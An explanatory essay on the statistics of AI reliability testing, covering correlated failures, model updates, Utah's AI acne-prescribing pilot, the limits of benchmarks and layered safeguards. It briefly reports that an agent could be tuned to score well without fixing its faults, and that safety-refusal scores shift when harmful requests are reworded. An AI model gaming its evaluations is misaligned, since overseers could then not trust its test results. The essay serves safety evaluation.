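Even a random sample provides little evidence about small groups. If 2% of a hospital's patients have unusual symptoms, 3,000 random cases include about 60 of them. If the system makes no errors on these 3,000 cases, its overall error rate is below 0.1%, but its rate for the unusual patients could be as high as about 5%. Showing that their rate is also below 0.1% would take 3,000 unusual patients, or a random sample of 150,000.

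Testers often add difficult cases to a test. This is a good way to find failures, but it doesn't directly measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers chose how often the difficult cases appear.

### When failures come together

A test with many similar cases provides less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose 3,000 test cases consist of 100 patient histories, each in 30 wordings. If the assistant gets either every wording of a history right or every wording wrong, the test contains only 100 independent cases. Passing every case then shows an error rate below 3%, rather than below 0.1%.

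Statisticians use this approximation for intermediate cases:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of versions of each history and r is the correlation between their results. With 30 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 cases provide about as much information as 190 independent cases.

Real failures also cluster. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 times that test vehicles from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Assuming independence, there was weak evidence that Waymo's rate per mile was falling by 2% a month, but after allowing for the extra variation, the researchers could not distinguish that trend from no change.

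Clustering also weakens the case for having one AI check another. If two models each fail on 1% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail on one case in 10,000. But if the second model also fails on half of the cases the first fails on, both fail on one in 200. Pan, Hong and Xie cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together and warn against multiplying their failure rates.

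### What an update does to the evidence

Pan, Hong and Xie recommend retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its model, instructions, tools or workflow change, because evidence from the earlier version may no longer apply.

Frequent updates therefore limit how much reliability anyone can demonstrate. A hospital that sees 100 emergency patients a day and checks every rating collects about 9,000 cases in three months. If the model changes every three months, the hospital cannot show an error rate below about 1 in 3,000 for any version, and it reaches that figure only when the version is about to be replaced. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take more than eight years with the same model.

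Test results from the old version can still be useful if the hospital compares the two versions. Suppose the old version rated 3,000 patients without an error. The hospital then runs both versions on 3,000 new patients, and doctors review only the cases where the ratings differ. If 2% differ, they review 60 cases instead of 3,000.

If none of the differences is a new mistake, the update introduces errors in fewer than about 0.1% of cases. Adding the old version's limit of 0.1% gives an error rate below 0.2% for the new version. We can be at least 90% confident in this combined limit, since each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

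### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI app issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The app, Nolla Derm, comes from the company Nolla Health. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

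- **The first 100 patients.** Two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before it reaches the patient.
- **Up to 500 patients.** The app issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
- **Later patients.** A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a person.

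To reach the next stage, the app needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot that misses a benchmark cannot advance.

If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the app's rate of serious errors is below about 3%. If they find none among the first 500, it is below about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among those 500.

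These limits require counting serious errors in the app's recommendations as well as injured patients. In the first stage, physicians can stop a dangerous prescription, so a lack of injuries is partly due to their work.

The agreement target is also less precise than it looks. If the app agrees with physicians on 95 of the first 100 patients, its true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. A trivial disagreement over two similar creams also lowers the percentage as much as a missed infection does.

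KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul. The article doesn't give an error count. If there had been no serious errors, the serious error rate would be below 0.03%, but only for patients and photographs like those in the test.

### What a short list of treatments adds

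The app can prescribe only topical acne treatments from a pre-approved list. A clinician handles anything else, and Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that severe or complex cases go to a doctor. The list excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause serious birth defects. If the prescribing software rejects everything off the list, the app cannot prescribe isotretinoin even when its model makes a mistake. This is far stronger protection than 500 error-free cases could provide.

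The list greatly reduces the harm a wrong prescription can do, so the state can accept more uncertainty about how often the app is wrong. The list doesn't prevent every serious error, though. Some creams irritate the skin or are unsuitable during pregnancy, and the app could mistake another disease for acne.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also requires the company to follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal. All parties must approve any changes to the proposal in writing, so evidence from early patients is more likely to apply to later ones.

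Utah has had to correct a sampling problem in an earlier pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Across 192 drugs, those 1,250 patients average fewer than seven per drug.

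Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medications before that group can advance. Under the old rule, a group could have advanced with only ten prescriptions. Ten prescriptions without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as about 26%, while 250 without an error lower that limit to about 1.2%.

### Whether a benchmark can certify safety

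Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that regulators should not approve AI based on benchmark scores. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of crashes well enough to infer that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Nobody has a similar theory of language models, so success on one set of questions doesn't guarantee success on others.

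Their experiment used 160 requests for dangerous help, which a safe model should refuse. They wrote each request in 20 ways, changing the formatting and the surrounding instructions but not the meaning, and gave them to 11 models. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between wordings, and for one it varied by 20.

The models were small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and newer ones may be more consistent. The experiment measured refusals of harmful requests, which is different from doing a legitimate job well. It still supports the narrower point that a score from one wording can be misleading.

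The rule of three puts an upper limit on a system's error rate without any theory of how the model works. If a hospital tests the system on 3,000 cases drawn at random from its own patients and finds no errors, it has a valid limit on the average error rate there for as long as the patients and the system stay the same. A public benchmark score can't provide this limit, however many questions the benchmark has, because they aren't a random sample of that hospital's patients. Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they say there is no reliable way to put a limit on the risk, but their pessimism is justified for a target of 1 in 100,000, because hardly any hospital could collect enough cases.

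They propose instead requiring human control of high-risk uses, with audits of real outputs, and relying on clear warnings for low-risk uses. They recognise that reviewers may approve outputs without properly checking them, and call for research on keeping experts engaged. Human control therefore needs testing too. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 10% of errors, a hospital could plant about 30 errors, and the reviewers would need to catch them all.

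### Thresholds that rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a minimum standard for agents that would cover consistency and safety, and would be stricter for agents with more autonomy. They don't give specific numbers.

By the rule of three, a system should need more testing when no one checks its work. Suppose a hospital will accept a wrong final rating for one patient in 1,000. If nurses reliably catch 80% of the assistant's mistakes, the assistant can be wrong in one case in 200, and showing that it meets this limit takes 600 cases without an error. Without the nurses, the assistant must meet the one-in-1,000 limit on its own, which takes 3,000 cases to show.

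Existing benchmarks are too small to show that a system meets a strict safety threshold. The airline test in the Princeton experiment had 26 sound tasks. Even if an agent broke no rules on them, its violation rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 11%. Running each task five times helps measure consistency, but it doesn't add new situations.

Consistency is easier to test, because nobody needs to know the right answer. A hospital can run the assistant twice on 10,000 sets of old notes and count by computer how often the ratings differ. If each patient has a single right rating, at least one of two differing ratings must be wrong. So if ratings differ for 2% of patients, the average error rate across the two runs is at least 1%. The hospital can reject an assistant on this evidence, but it can't approve one, because the assistant may give the same wrong rating twice.

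Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could tune an agent to score well without fixing its underlying faults. They consider good scores necessary but not sufficient for release.

### Combining tests with other safeguards

Pan, Hong and Xie recommend an approach that reliability engineers already use for other machines. Before giving a system more autonomy, its operator writes a "reliability case", which states what counts as a failure, the operating conditions, the evidence, and which changes would make that evidence out of date. The operator then tests the system, restricts what it can do, monitors it in use, and prepares to stop it or reverse its actions. After each repair, engineers compare the new failure rate with the previous one.

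Combining safeguards can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose an assistant handles 300 cases without an error, so its error rate is below 1%. Reviewers catch all 30 planted errors, so they miss fewer than 10%. If both limits hold, fewer than 0.1% of patients end up with a wrong rating. The hospital has supported this claim with 330 cases instead of the 3,000 it would need if it tested only the final ratings, although its confidence falls to about 90%.

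This calculation works only if reviewers catch the assistant's real mistakes as often as the planted ones. They may not, because patients who confuse the assistant may also confuse nurses. If reviewers miss half of the real mistakes, the limit on wrong ratings rises to 0.5%.

Some restrictions limit losses without any estimate of the failure rate. If a shop's payment system rejects refunds above $50, an agent that wrongly approves 1% of requests costs the shop at most 50 cents per request on average. The shop can also recover some payments later. The harm from a triage assistant can't be capped this way, because one wrong rating can lead to a patient's death.

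Monitoring limits how long a fault lasts, but the fault affects some people before anyone notices it. When physicians review a random 10% of prescriptions, an average of ten errors will have occurred by the time they see one, unless a side effect or complaint reveals the problem sooner. That may be acceptable for acne creams but not for sepsis treatments.

The engineers' approach is sensible, but Pan, Hong and Xie acknowledge that, for many of these controls, nobody has measured how much they improve the reliability of agents in use.

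### Whether people meet the same standard

Medical schools don't watch a student treat 3,000 patients without an error before awarding a degree, so it may seem unfair to demand this of software, especially if patients would otherwise wait months for a doctor. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts whom Sunil cites may be open to AI prescribing, but they want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who go through years of education, testing and training.

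Comparing AI with people can make the target much easier to reach. If nurses give the wrong urgency level to 5% of patients, 60 cases without an error are enough to show that an assistant does better. An assistant with a true error rate of 3% would usually make at least one error in 60 cases, so the hospital would need about 630 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that it is better. A large hospital could collect that many, but the comparison is fair only if the assistant's errors are no more harmful than the nurses'.

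The main reply is that everyone who uses the same model is exposed to the same errors. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that an AI system's mistakes can spread silently, while a person's may be isolated. Suppose 1,000 doctors each see 1,000 patients a year, and each doctor has a 1% chance of holding a mistaken belief that harms 5% of that doctor's patients. In a typical year, about ten doctors hold the belief and about 500 patients are harmed.

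Now suppose one model treats all million patients and has the same 1% chance of the same fault. Most likely nobody suffers, but there is a 1% chance that 50,000 people do. On average, 500 people suffer in both cases. But with the single model, a second opinion from another hospital won't help, because that hospital uses the same model.

Sharing a model has advantages too. One correction can protect every patient, whereas doctors who make the same mistake each have to learn from it separately. Hospitals can also share the work of testing. If 1,000 hospitals use the same version of a triage assistant, each needs to contribute only 300 checked cases to reach 300,000. If the assistant makes no errors in those cases, that is enough to show that its average error rate across the hospitals is below 1 in 100,000. But the 300 cases from any one hospital would show only that the assistant's error rate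 there is below 1%.
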